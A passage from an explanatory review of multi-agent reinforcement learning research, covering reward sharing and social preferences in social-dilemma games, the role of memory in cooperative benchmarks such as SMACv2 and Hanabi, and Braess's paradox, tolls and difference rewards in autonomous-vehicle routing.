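Guo and colleagues also tried intermediate amounts of sharing. They express these as a ratio that runs from 0 for own reward to 1 for common reward:

| Game | Own reward | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
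| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, where agents can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together, a ratio of 0.25 brings almost the whole gain. In Clean Up, every intermediate ratio does better than the common reward, and a ratio of 0.5 nearly doubles the result, from 970 to 1,780. The results at 0.5 and 0.75 vary too much (±340 and ±410) to be sure which is better, but the improvement from 970 to 1,780 is large even compared with that variation.

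This is strange if we consider only incentives, because agents with a common reward are rewarded for exactly what the researchers measure. The likely explanation is that a common reward makes credit assignment harder, meaning that it is harder to work out which action led to which reward. Each agent's signal also depends on what the other six do. If the seven agents' rewards vary independently and by equal amounts, an agent's own reward accounts for only 14 per cent of the variation in the signal it learns from. At s = 0.25, the figure is 40 per cent. An agent can then learn more easily that picking apples is rewarding, and it still receives enough of the others' rewards to make cleaning worthwhile.

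Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe two problems in teams with one joint reward. An agent can receive spurious rewards, which its teammates earned but it wrongly attributes to its own actions. An agent can also become lazy, never learning to contribute because its teammates do well enough without it. They trace the lazy agent problem to partial observability, since an agent that can't see what its teammates are doing can't tell their successes from its own. They propose learning to split the team's estimated return into a part for each agent to learn from. Difference rewards, a related remedy, give each agent a reward equal to the difference its own action makes to the total.

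Guo and colleagues think this explanation fits their Clean Up result, but they didn't test the explanation separately. Willis and colleagues give the same reason for their finding that partial sharing did best in both Harvest and Clean Up. However, most of the differences in their results between neighbouring values of s below the self-interest level were small enough to be due to chance.

Gift Refinement is the exception, because any reduction in sharing lowered the return considerably. Guo and colleagues suspect that agents there have an especially strong incentive to keep their tokens. Yet an agent that gives up one token creates three for another agent. By the formula above, a single gift among five agents therefore increases the giver's reward after sharing whenever s is below 3/7, and a common reward corresponds to s = 1/5. The agents may also have had trouble learning the benefit of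 a gift, which appears only when another agent uses the tokens later.

Poor credit assignment over time can look like a social dilemma. Willis and colleagues studied a game in which a red mushroom gives the group 2 points fewer than a blue one but gives more to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points, shared among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Agents with their own rewards ate almost only red mushrooms, which looked selfish. But the Schelling diagram showed that they would generally have earned more for themselves with the more generous policy, because the others would later have eaten green mushrooms too. The problem was therefore the learning algorithm rather than the agents' objective. The algorithm missed this delayed benefit unless training started with one agent and added the rest gradually.

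### Guilt, envy and a taste for others' success

Sharing rewards is one of several ways to change an agent's objective. Hughes and colleagues gave agents an aversion to inequality, which they borrowed from behavioural economics. For a single round, the formula is

uᵢ = rᵢ − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

where each average runs over all the other agents, and an agent that is not ahead (or behind) counts as zero. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. In the grid games, where agents earn points at different moments, the comparison uses a running total in which older rewards gradually fade.

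Guilt was effective in Clean Up, where two agents in groups of five guilty agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the collective return was high. An agent that picks apples while others get none is penalised immediately, and the quickest way to reduce the penalty is to clean so that apples grow for the rest. Envy didn't help in Clean Up, but it did in Harvest, where an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. One envious agent in five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined those that took too much, but the fines used up a huge part of the group's gains.

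When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward that represents guilt or envy, the benefit disappeared. The reward seems to work partly by giving an immediate signal about harm that would otherwise show up only much later. Changing the agents' objective can therefore make up for their difficulty in learning about the distant future. This is one reason why it is hard to tell whether a group failed because of its agents' objectives or because of that difficulty.

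Social value orientation is another such change, which McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, studied in a version of Harvest. It expresses an agent's preference as an angle. At any time, the actual angle is

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

and the agent receives rᵢ − w |θ* − θ|, where θ* is its preferred angle and w sets how much it cares. At 0° it wants only itself to earn anything, and at 90° only the others.

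Guo and colleagues trained agents with five different angles. In open Harvest, the collective return was 80 at 0°, 68 at 45° and 255 at 90°. In Clean Up, it was 0, 51 and 1,411 at the same angles. Returns were poor at 45°, even though that angle stands for equal concern, because θ is 45° whenever an agent earns as much as the others do on average. This includes the case where all seven strip the patches together and share the apples equally. A preference for equality therefore gives an agent no reason to leave apples unpicked if the others take just as many.

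### Agents with different owners

A company that trains its own team of warehouse robots can give them any reward it likes. When the agents belong to different owners, each owner chooses its agent's objective, and a considerate agent may be a bad choice for its owner. Hughes and colleagues found their guilty agents "quite exploitable", and guilt led to cooperation only if enough of the group had it. They object to a common reward because the group's total may not be available to the agents, for instance when owners keep their rewards private.

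In their 2023 paper, Willis and colleagues argue that self-interested agents have no reason to adopt such inner motives, and they see reward exchange as a way around this. In an exchange, agents transfer actual rewards, so each can still care only about what it receives. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two selfish agents would sign a contract with s = 0.6 because it raises each one's result from −2 to −1. The method needs a currency that all agents value equally and a way to make the agreement binding. For the second requirement, Willis and colleagues mention legal contracts, smart contracts that execute automatically on a blockchain, and programs that inspect each other's code before they act. In a later paper, they suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits, so that each would lose by depleting the others' stocks.

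A public authority could also impose a Pigovian tax, a charge equal to the damage that an action does to others. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning the best such tax for sequential social dilemmas. This requires somebody with the power to collect the tax and a good estimate of the damage. Hua and colleagues consider making that estimate a key difficulty.

In larger groups, an owner that stays out of a voluntary contract while the others sign can profit from their restraint and keep all of its own harvest. In open Harvest, one such agent is enough to destroy the benefit for everyone. Requiring all owners to sign before the contract takes effect would remove the advantage of waiting for the others, but it would also give every owner a veto.

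## StarCraft, Overcooked and Hanabi: how often memory helps

The agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up saw only the area around them and apparently had no memory of what they had seen earlier. Their rewards made such a large difference that it is hard to tell how much the lack of memory hurt their performance. Team games with a common reward are better for measuring this effect, since selfishness can't affect the result. Researchers have built standard collections of such games, including battles from the video game StarCraft II, the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, and can train the same team on each game with and without memory.

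### Why hidden information calls for memory

An agent that sees the full state needs no memory, but an agent that sees only part of it may. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) showed how much reward an agent can lose by having no memory in the second case. Their example has two states, which look the same to the agent, and two actions, A and B. Action A always leads to one state and B to the other, so the state is a record of the agent's last action. The agent receives a reward of R when it switches actions and −R when it repeats one.

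An agent that remembers its last action can switch at every step. A memoryless agent that doesn't randomise always picks the same action, because it always sees the same thing. At best, its first action happens to count as a switch, and every later one is a repeat:

- with memory: R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)
- without memory: R − γR − γ²R − … = R − γR/(1 − γ)

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and −8. At γ = 0.99 they are 100 and −98, so raising the discount factor can't make up for the missing memory.

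Choosing between A and B by coin toss at each step earns 0 on average, which is why Singh and colleagues propose that memoryless agents should randomise. The agent could also alternate between A and B on a fixed schedule, which earns R at every step except possibly the first. Such a policy is open-loop, meaning that it ignores the agent's observations and depends only on the time step.

This example is a worst case. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, a later paper, notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, although finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. Experiments are therefore needed to show how much memory matters in practice.

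### Teams with partial views

The usual model for these team games is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Unlike in the stochastic game of the first section, all agents receive the same reward, and each gets its own observation, which may show only part of the state. The agents can't pool their observations during play unless the game gives them a way to communicate.

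To act well, an agent may have to infer both the hidden state of the environment and what its teammates, who have made different observations, will do next. In principle, it would keep a probability for every combination of hidden state and teammates' past observations. Researchers can compute this exactly only in very small problems, so in practice they give each agent a recurrent network and rely on training to make the network's memory retain whatever is useful.

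Teams with recurrent networks have done well on the standard benchmarks. This may be because they have learned this kind of reasoning, or because the benchmarks don't require it.

### Thirty-seven tasks with and without memory

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested this on 37 scenarios. They used independent PPO (IPPO), which was also used in the Harvest and Clean Up experiments, and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO). Both algorithms train a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return. In IPPO each agent has its own critic, while MAPPO's critic also uses information from the rest of the team. The critic is used only during training, so the agents still act separately.

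Each algorithm had a feed-forward version, which is strictly reactive because it acts on the current observation alone, and a recurrent version, which has a memory. Tessera and colleagues tuned the settings for each scenario, trained with ten random seeds and used a discount factor γ of 0.99 throughout.

For each pair of runs with the same seed, scenario and algorithm, they subtracted the feed-forward team's average return from the recurrent team's. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, to check whether the positive ones outweighed the negative ones by more than chance would explain. If memory made no difference, for example, ten pairs would all favour the recurrent version only once in 1,024 times.

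A gain in return didn't count unless the recurrent agents also used their memory. To check this, Tessera and colleagues measured what they call history–action relevance:

(uncertainty about the action given the observation − uncertainty given observation and history) / (uncertainty given the observation)

Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, the standard measure from information theory. In the two-state example, the observation leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the agent will play A or B. An agent that alternates scores 1, because its last action removes all of that uncertainty, and an agent that tosses a coin scores 0. Estimates from limited data can be above 0 by chance, so Tessera and colleagues compared each score with the one they got after shuffling the agent's actions within each episode.

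Memory brought a significant gain in 16 of the 37 scenarios:

| Collection | What the agents do | Scenarios where memory helped |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | move to landmarks, in some tasks exchanging messages | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | fight StarCraft-style battles | 9 of 9 |
| SMAX, version 2 maps | the same with random teams and positions | 3 of 3 |
| MaBrax | each control some of a robot's joints | 1 of 5 |
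| Hanabi | play cards, seeing every hand but their own | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | cook together in a fully visible kitchen | 0 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | cook together with some information hidden | 0 of 11 |

The history–action score was above its shuffled baseline in all 37 scenarios. The agents' actions therefore always reflected the past to some degree, but in more than half of the scenarios this brought no measurable benefit. Tessera and colleagues suggest that much of what the agents remembered was redundant, because the current observation already contained what they needed. In MaBrax, for instance, the current angles and speeds of a robot's joints may be enough to decide how to move them next.

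The overall figure of 43 per cent depends heavily on the choice of scenarios, since 16 of the 37 come from Overcooked. In the five Overcooked V1 layouts, each agent sees the whole kitchen, so the best joint policy needs no memory and a gain from it would have been surprising. Memory helped in exactly half of the other 32 scenarios.

Wang and Zhang's criticism of agents that map observations directly to actions has some merit in the 16 scenarios where memory helped. But the improvement there came from using a recurrent network, which has been routine in MARL for years and doesn't involve planning or a generative world model.

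### What a missing gain can mean

The results where memory brought no gain are harder to interpret. A recurrent network can learn to ignore its memory, so the best policy it can represent should be about as good as the best feed-forward one, or better. Yet in nine of the eleven Overcooked V2 layouts, the median difference favoured the feed-forward team, and in one V1 layout the recurrent team was behind by 220 points. Unless these deficits are due to chance, they must come from training. If recurrent networks are harder to train on these tasks, that could also hide a real benefit of memory.

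The problem is clearest in Hanabi, where memory produced a median gain of only 0.28 points out of a maximum of 25, and the gain was not significant. One would expect memory to be valuable in this game, because players see their teammates' cards but not their own and have to work out what they hold from their teammates' clues. Why a teammate gave a particular clue at that moment often matters as much as what the clue says.

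The same researchers had found a similar result a year earlier. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) concluded that agents can solve this version of Hanabi without any notion of history. They also mention that each agent observed the entire discard pile, so it could see part of the history without memory, as agents could in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when they saw the last joint action. In 2026 they gave a different explanation, that IPPO and MAPPO fail to make meaningful use of recurrent networks on this task. Comparing the two versions can't separate these explanations, because it only shows what these particular learners gained from memory. Tessera and colleagues list this among their limitations and expect that stronger or weaker algorithms could give different results for the same scenario.

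### Agents that succeed without looking

A team can also do well without using its observations. Tessera and colleagues showed this in 2025 with the Prediction Game. At every step, each of four agents picks an action and, at the same time, predicts what the other three will pick. All four share a reward for correct predictions. Each agent sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step.

Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO agents with and without memory. They also trained "blind" versions, which received no observations at all, not even their own past actions or the time. The last column shows the score after the researchers replaced two of the four agents with simple fixed programs, without any further training:

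| Agents | With the partners they trained with | With two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents scored about 9 out of 10 because they had formed a convention, an arbitrary pattern that agents settle on when they train together. Suppose there are four actions and one agent happens to pick the third slightly more often than the other three. Its partners then earn more by predicting the third action. Once they do, the agent earns more by picking it, because the reward is shared. These adjustments reinforce each other until the agent almost always picks the third action and its partners almost always predict it. The agents can form this convention without seeing anything because they are all learning at the same time, although none of them accounts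 for the others' learning.

Each replacement program starts at a random point in a cycle of actions and repeats each action for a few steps before moving on to the next. A learner can't use its convention to predict what these programs will do. With four actions, it can still predict its one remaining learning partner but is right about each of the two programs only a quarter of the time, so overall it is right (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2 of the time. This rough estimate is close to the scores in the table.

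The agents that could see did hardly better with the new partners than the blind ones, and the feed-forward agents did slightly worse. Being able to see and remember helped little because the sighted agents had also learned to rely on the convention. Tessera and colleagues found that the agents' actions depended only weakly on their observations and memory.

They then trained new agents alongside two of the fixed programs from the start. This time the recurrent agents learned to recognise each program's cycle and predict its next action. The feed-forward agents did worse, and the blind ones failed. So the recurrent network could use its memory, but did so only when training required it. The same was true in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents learned to adapt to their opponents during a game only if they trained with opponents they couldn't know in advance.

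Calling the blind agents reactive would be misleading, because they don't react to anything. Their weakness comes from training and testing with the same partners. Most benchmarks evaluate agents this way, so they never reveal when agents rely on a convention. A convention is harmless if the team will stay together, as a company's own warehouse robots might, but it becomes a problem when agents have to work with people or other companies' machines.

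### From SMAC to SMACv2

Critics could cite the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) as evidence that reactive methods fail. In this benchmark, each agent controls one unit of a small army that fights the game's built-in AI. By 2022, several methods won almost every battle in most of its 14 scenarios. Researchers then introduced a second version, SMACv2, and win rates fell sharply. *MAGIC* (2026) tested the same methods on both versions and still found a drop. MAPPO won 94 per cent of battles on 3s5z, an original map, and 48 per cent on a SMACv2 map with five Protoss units on each side. For QMIX, another standard method, the figures were 92 and 37 per cent.

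High scores on the original StarCraft maps did not always require agents to see allies or enemies. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained open-loop agents that knew only which unit they controlled and how many steps had passed. On several maps, including 3s5z, these agents won as often as agents with normal observations, and on others they still had high win rates. Open-loop teams failed to learn a good policy on only four maps.

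This was possible because every battle on a given map began with the same units in the same places, and little that happened afterwards was random. If nothing varies, some fixed sequence of actions is always optimal, like the A, B, A, B schedule in the two-state example.

SMACv2 makes such sequences useless through three changes:

- The game draws the types of unit in each army at random before every battle.
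- It also randomises where the units start. Sometimes the armies face each other, and sometimes the enemies surround the agents.
- Units have the sight and attack ranges of the real game, apart from a minimum attack range, where previously all types had the same.

Ellis and colleagues found that open-loop agents couldn't learn a good policy on any of the new SMACv2 maps. SMACv2 requires more reactive behaviour than SMAC did, in that an agent has to look at the battle and respond to it. The drop in scores shows that the old benchmark was too predictable.

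The methods whose scores fell were not strictly reactive either, since the normal QMIX and MAPPO agents received their full history of observations in the experiments on the original maps. A lack of memory therefore can't explain why these methods struggle on the new maps after mastering the old ones.

In the SMAX results, memory helped on the SMACv2-style maps and on all nine of the original-style maps. The gains on 2s3z and 3s5z were among the largest, although a fixed sequence of actions was enough on these maps in SMAC. One possible reason, which neither study tests, is that a recurrent network can keep track of time. A feed-forward agent can't follow a fixed sequence of actions unless it observes the timestep. SMAX is a separate implementation of these battles, so the comparison is loose. Still, a gain from memory need not come from reasoning about hidden information.

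### Where scores stand in 2026

If the difficulty of SMACv2 came mainly from what the agents can't see, showing them everything should help a great deal. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this comparison. It also introduces LMAC, in which a language model designs the messages that agents send each other. The first three rows of the table give its win rates after 3 million training steps, in battles of five against five:

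| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 62% | 48% | 35% |
| QMIX with the full state | 65% | 56% | 40% |
| LMAC | 68% | 58% | 42% |
| MARL-GPT | 93% | 89% | 74% |

Seeing the full state raised QMIX's win rate by only 3 to 8 percentage points. This may understate the value of the hidden information, because a larger input can slow learning, and LMAC did slightly better with messages than QMIX did with the full state. Even so, most losses seem to have other causes. The most likely is the variety of situations the agents have to handle. *MUTE* (2026), another study of communication, similarly observes that SMACv2 emphasises random positions and unit types more than explicit coordination.

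The last row comes from a leaderboard, Wizwand's *Multi-agent reinforcement learning on SMAC v2 (5v5 and 5v6 Matchups)*, which lists MARL-GPT's results from April 2026. Specialist agents, each trained on a single task, score about two points lower. The amount of training may differ, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the rows above, but they show that learned policies can exceed win rates of around 50 per cent. Learned policies now generally do well in battles between equal armies with two of the three races. When five agents face six enemies, MARL-GPT wins 63 per cent of battles with Terran units, 54 per cent with Protoss and 46 per cent with Zerg. Standard methods remain well short of perfect. *MASTARS* (2026), published in November, used QMIX to collect example battles and reports that QMIX's win rates did not come close to 100 per cent, which it attributes to the randomness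 and difficulty of SMACv2.

Ellis and colleagues also built a harder variant in which hidden information does matter. Once one agent has spotted an enemy, its teammates can't see that enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close range. The agents also no longer get a list of the targets within reach. With six agents against five enemies, QMIX and MAPPO struggled to reach modest win rates, whereas they came close to solving some of the same maps when all the agents could see every enemy in range. Remembering its own observations doesn't directly help an agent locate an enemy it has never seen, so it has to infer the enemy's position from what its teammates do.

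## Route choice on congested roads: the cost of each driver's best route

Drivers choosing routes can do badly even with full information, unlike StarCraft agents, which can lose because they don't see enough of the battle. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which adding a road makes every journey take longer, although all drivers know the travel times and take the fastest route available.

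### A free road that slows everyone down

One unit of traffic, made up of a great many drivers, travels from S to T. There are two routes, one through A and one through B. Two of the four roads get slower as more drivers use them, and x stands for the share of drivers on the road:

| Road | Travel time |
|---|---|
| S to A | x |
| A to T | 1 |
| S to B | 1 |
| B to T | x |

The two routes are mirror images, so the drivers split evenly and each journey takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

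Now a link from A to B opens that takes no time at all. The first driver to go S–A–B–T needs only 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, so others follow. Suppose that a share z of the drivers uses the link and the rest split evenly between the old routes. Each of the two congestible roads then carries (1 + z)/2, and the journey times are

- with the link: 1 + z
- on either old route: 1.5 + z/2

When a fraction z of drivers use the link, it is faster than the old routes by (1 − z)/2. Once more than half have switched, drivers on the link take longer than the original 1.5, but those still on an old route take even longer. The link stays faster until everyone uses it, and every journey then takes 2.

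When all drivers use the link, going back to an old route would also take 2, so nobody gains by switching. Traffic researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium, which is the Nash equilibrium of route choice. Everyone's travel time would return to 1.5 if all drivers agreed to ignore the link.

More memory or better foresight wouldn't help a lone driver, because even a perfect traffic forecast would show that no route is faster than the link. Caring about future journeys doesn't help either. Restraint was worthwhile in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the partner responded to it, but in a crowd of drivers nobody notices when one stays off the link. With 1,000 drivers, the first to return to an old route shortens every other driver's journey by 0.001. These savings total about 1, or half of a whole journey, but the driver who switched gets none of them.

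### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures such losses as the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total that any assignment of drivers to routes could achieve. In Braess's network, the total is 1.5 + z²/2. This is lowest, at 1.5, when no one uses the link, and it is 2 at equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 2/1.5 = 4/3.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that a planner who could dictate every route would cut total travel time by at most a quarter, however large the network, if the delay on every road is linear, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the traffic. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga note in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) that large networks aren't needed to reach this limit. Two parallel roads are enough, one that always takes 1 unit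 of time and one that takes x, the fraction of drivers who use it. All drivers choose the second road and each trip takes 1, while an even split would lower the average to 0.75. This example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou.

The bound depends on how travel time grows with traffic. If the second road takes x⁴ instead of x, the equilibrium time is still 1, but the best split averages 0.465, so the ratio is 2.15. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases. The bound also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. *The Price of Anarchy for Selfish Ring Routing is Two* (2012) gives a bound of 2.5 for a finite number of drivers with linear delays, and adds that the ratio depends on whether one measures the total delay or something else, such as the longest delay.

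The bound also does not predict how much a particular city loses. In Braess's network, the loss appears only when traffic is between half a unit and two units. With less traffic, the link is the best route for everyone, and with more, the congestible roads are so slow that nobody uses the link. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) studies light and heavy traffic for networks in general.

The price of anarchy describes drivers at equilibrium, which learning agents may not reach. Garrido-Merchán points out that the 4/3 bound also holds for no-regret learners, which in the long run do at least as well on average as they would have with any single fixed route. Closing the remaining gap requires a toll, because a better learning algorithm would only optimise the same selfish objective.

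### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

Suppose a road carries traffic x and takes time c(x), so that its drivers spend x·c(x) on it in total. A little more traffic raises this total at the rate

c(x) + x·c′(x)

where c′ is the slope of the delay. The first term is the newcomer's own travel time. The second is the extra delay for everyone already on the road, which a selfish driver ignores. A marginal-cost toll charges the driver exactly this second term.

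Drivers who count both time and toll choose the route with the lowest sum of the two. At equilibrium, no driver can lower this sum by switching, so no small shift of traffic between routes would lower the total travel time. With linear delays, a traffic pattern that no small shift can improve has the lowest possible total travel time, so the drivers' choices produce the pattern a planner would have chosen.

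In Braess's network, the toll on each congestible road equals x. With half of the drivers on each old route, a journey takes 0.5 on the congestible road and 1 on the other, and the toll adds 0.5, for a total of 2. The total using the link would also be 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2, so drivers gain nothing by switching to it, and journeys take 1.5 again. But each driver's time and tolls still add up to 2, the same total as before the toll. Drivers are better off only if whoever collects the money returns it or spends it on something they value.

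To set this toll, an authority needs to know how much traffic each road carries and how steeply its delay rises, but not who is driving or where they are going. Learning agents can also receive the charge as part of their reward instead of paying money. *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) does this by summing both terms over the roads on a route and using the negative of the sum as the reward.

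In Braess's network, a toll that is too low still shortens the average journey. If drivers pay a fraction τ of the correct toll, the share that uses the link is (1 − τ)/(1 + τ). Half the correct toll leaves a third of the drivers on the link and an average journey time of 1.56, which removes almost 90 per cent of the loss. Even a tenth of the toll removes about a third. Low tolls can be less effective on other networks. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sharon and colleagues in which underestimated tolls could leave traffic about as slow as no tolls.

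### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, approached the problem from machine learning. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked what reward each agent in a large system should have so that the system as a whole does well and avoids effects such as Braess's paradox. Their answer was the difference reward:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

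G is the group's result, and G₋ᵢ is what the result would have been without agent i if everything else had stayed the same. Agent i's action affects G but not G₋ᵢ, so changing it changes Dᵢ by exactly as much as it changes G. They called Dᵢ the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never lived.

A common reward has this property too, but subtracting G₋ᵢ removes much of the noise from other agents' actions that probably held back learning in Clean Up.

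If G is the negative of total travel time, the difference reward is the negative of the sum of the driver's own time and the delay they cause others. The toll has the same two terms. Garrido-Merchán also finds the formula in auction theory, where the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges each bidder for the harm their presence does to the other bidders.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) uses a version of Braess's network with six travellers. The congestible roads take 10x, the other two take 50 + x and the new link takes 10 + x, where x is now the number of travellers on that road. Each trip takes 83 without the link. When the link is added, two travellers end up on each of the three routes and each trip takes 92.

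The difference reward works in this example. A selfish traveller stays on the link because switching to an old route would take 93 instead of 92, but the switch would lower the total from 552 to 524. Without this traveller, the total would be 399, so the difference reward is 399 − 552 = −153 on the link and 399 − 524 = −125 on the old route. The improvement of 28 equals the fall in the total. The difference reward also leads the other traveller to leave the link, which returns all six to 83.

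Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated data networks of 5 to 18 routers, where agents sent packets towards their destinations. The conventional method had access to the load on every router and sent each packet along the path with the lowest current cost. The learning agents had access only to the loads on their own outgoing links. Each agent looked up the most similar situation in its records and chose the link with the best estimated difference reward.

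On the six-traveller network with a load of four, opening the new link raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 under shortest-path routing, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 with the learning agents. Across all the networks, costs were up to 32 per cent higher under shortest-path routing than with the learning agents.

However, in these runs, half of the routing decisions were made by a version of the algorithm that knew all the loads and could therefore calculate the reward instead of estimating it. Without this help, the learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on the six-traveller network, and worse than it on a larger network where more routers had a choice. The experiments are therefore good evidence for the reward itself, but much weaker evidence that simple agents can estimate it.

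Looking ahead does matter in this model, because the cost of using a router depends on its recent load, so a packet sent now also slows down later traffic. Wolpert and Tumer prove that even a router that minimises the cost of all current traffic can do worse over time than one that also considers future traffic. But a longer horizon helps the group only if the router already accounts for other agents' packets.

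### Fleets that learn their routes

A research group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków has studied what happens when self-driving cars use reinforcement learning to choose their routes. Its software, RouteRL (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), connects standard MARL algorithms to SUMO, a traffic simulator that models each vehicle individually, including how it follows the car in front.

Each episode is one day's commute. At first all drivers are simulated humans, who gradually settle on routes that have been fast for them. Some of them then switch to autonomous vehicles, which keep the same trips and departure times but learn their routes from scratch. A vehicle typically sees which routes earlier departures have taken, then chooses its own. On arrival, its reward is the negative of its travel time. Each vehicle makes only one decision per episode, so the discount factor has no effect.

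The simplest test has 22 drivers and two routes. Drivers on the shorter route must give way where the two meet. Everyone does best when all take the shorter route, and no driver then has a reason to switch. With human drivers only, the average journey takes 53.1 seconds. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman et al., 2025) reports that a single learning vehicle quickly finds that the shorter route is best. When ten selfish vehicles learned at once, most algorithms failed to settle on that route even after thousands of simulated days. With independent Q-learning, the learning vehicles averaged 68.7 seconds and the remaining humans 67.9. MAPPO did best, averaging 57.4 seconds for the learning vehicles and 51.2 for the humans.

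A likely cause is that ten vehicles were changing their routes at once, which naive learners don't account for. Selfishness can't be the cause, because the selfish choice is also the best choice for the group.

The same difficulty appears in whole towns. For their benchmark *URB*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) turned 40 per cent of drivers into learning vehicles on three real road networks and trained them for 6,000 simulated days. IPPO and independent Q-learning used each vehicle's own travel time as the reward, while MAPPO and QMIX used the fleet's. The table shows the algorithm with the fastest fleet on each network, from the best of three runs, with average times in minutes:

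| Network | Vehicles | Humans only | Algorithm | Fleet | Remaining humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Arnoult | 222 | 3.15 | QMIX | 3.12 | about 3.25 |
| Provins | 523 | 2.80 | IPPO | 2.92 | about 2.85 |
| Ingolstadt | 1,035 | 4.21 | QMIX | 4.55 | about 4.23 |

No algorithm beat the human drivers except in the smallest town. A simple rule with no learning, which always takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads, gave the fleet travel times of 3.01, 2.76 and 4.37 minutes, better than the best learner in all three towns. These losses are therefore weak evidence about the price of anarchy, because the vehicles had not reached an equilibrium and many could have shortened their own trips by choosing differently.

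### A small weight on other people's time

The Kraków group has also tried adding the delay that a vehicle causes to its reward. In the most recent of these studies, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, use

rᵢ = −(own travel time) − β × (extra travel time for everyone else)

With β = 0, this is the selfish reward, and with β = 1 it is the full difference reward.

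On the two-route network, a similar reward helped a great deal. Psarou and colleagues report that with independent deep Q-learning, average times fell from 64.1 to 59.2 seconds for the fleet and from 70.3 to 51.7 for the humans. The reward seems to have made the right route easier to learn, since each driver's best route was already the best for all and there was no conflict of interest to resolve. In Saint-Arnoult, with 10 learning vehicles among 111, the same idea saved 5 seconds out of a total of 27,494, well within the variation between runs.

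The 2026 study is larger and more successful. It covers Ingolstadt and Provins, and the vehicles are independent learners that use REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, and train for 10,000 simulated days. These are the changes in average travel time in Ingolstadt, compared with the time before 40 per cent of the drivers switched:

| Weight β | Humans | Fleet | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
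| 0 (selfish) | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
| 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |
| 0.2 | about 1% longer | about 2.5% shorter | about 0.4% shorter |

This time the selfish fleet learned well enough to beat the drivers it replaced. It also lowered the average travel time over all vehicles, which was possible because the simulated humans choose partly at random and so leave room for improvement. The harm fell on the remaining human drivers, whose journeys got longer. When the fleet gave a small weight to other people's time, this harm fell by about a third. Psarou and colleagues add that the fleet also benefited from this change, but its gain of 0.05 percentage points is tiny compared with the variation of about 0.7 between runs.

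The total got worse at larger weights, even though in theory β = 1 aligns each vehicle's reward perfectly with it. In Ingolstadt the total was already worse at 0.2 than with selfish vehicles, and in Provins it got worse at 1. The theory only guarantees that the best assignment of routes is an equilibrium, and learners may fail to find it. One possible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that the social term is noisy. It adds up small changes in the travel times of a thousand other vehicles, and at higher weights these fluctuations may mask the vehicle's own travel time.

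Difference rewards also require knowing how the day would have gone without a particular car, which no road sensor can measure. Psarou and colleagues work this out by simulating each day again with one vehicle missing. For the 414 learning vehicles in Ingolstadt, this means more than 4 million extra simulations. When they gave the social reward only to the 40 per cent of vehicles whose choices affect traffic most, the number fell to about 2.5 million, including the runs needed to identify those vehicles. Human journeys were then 1.25 per cent longer than before the switch.

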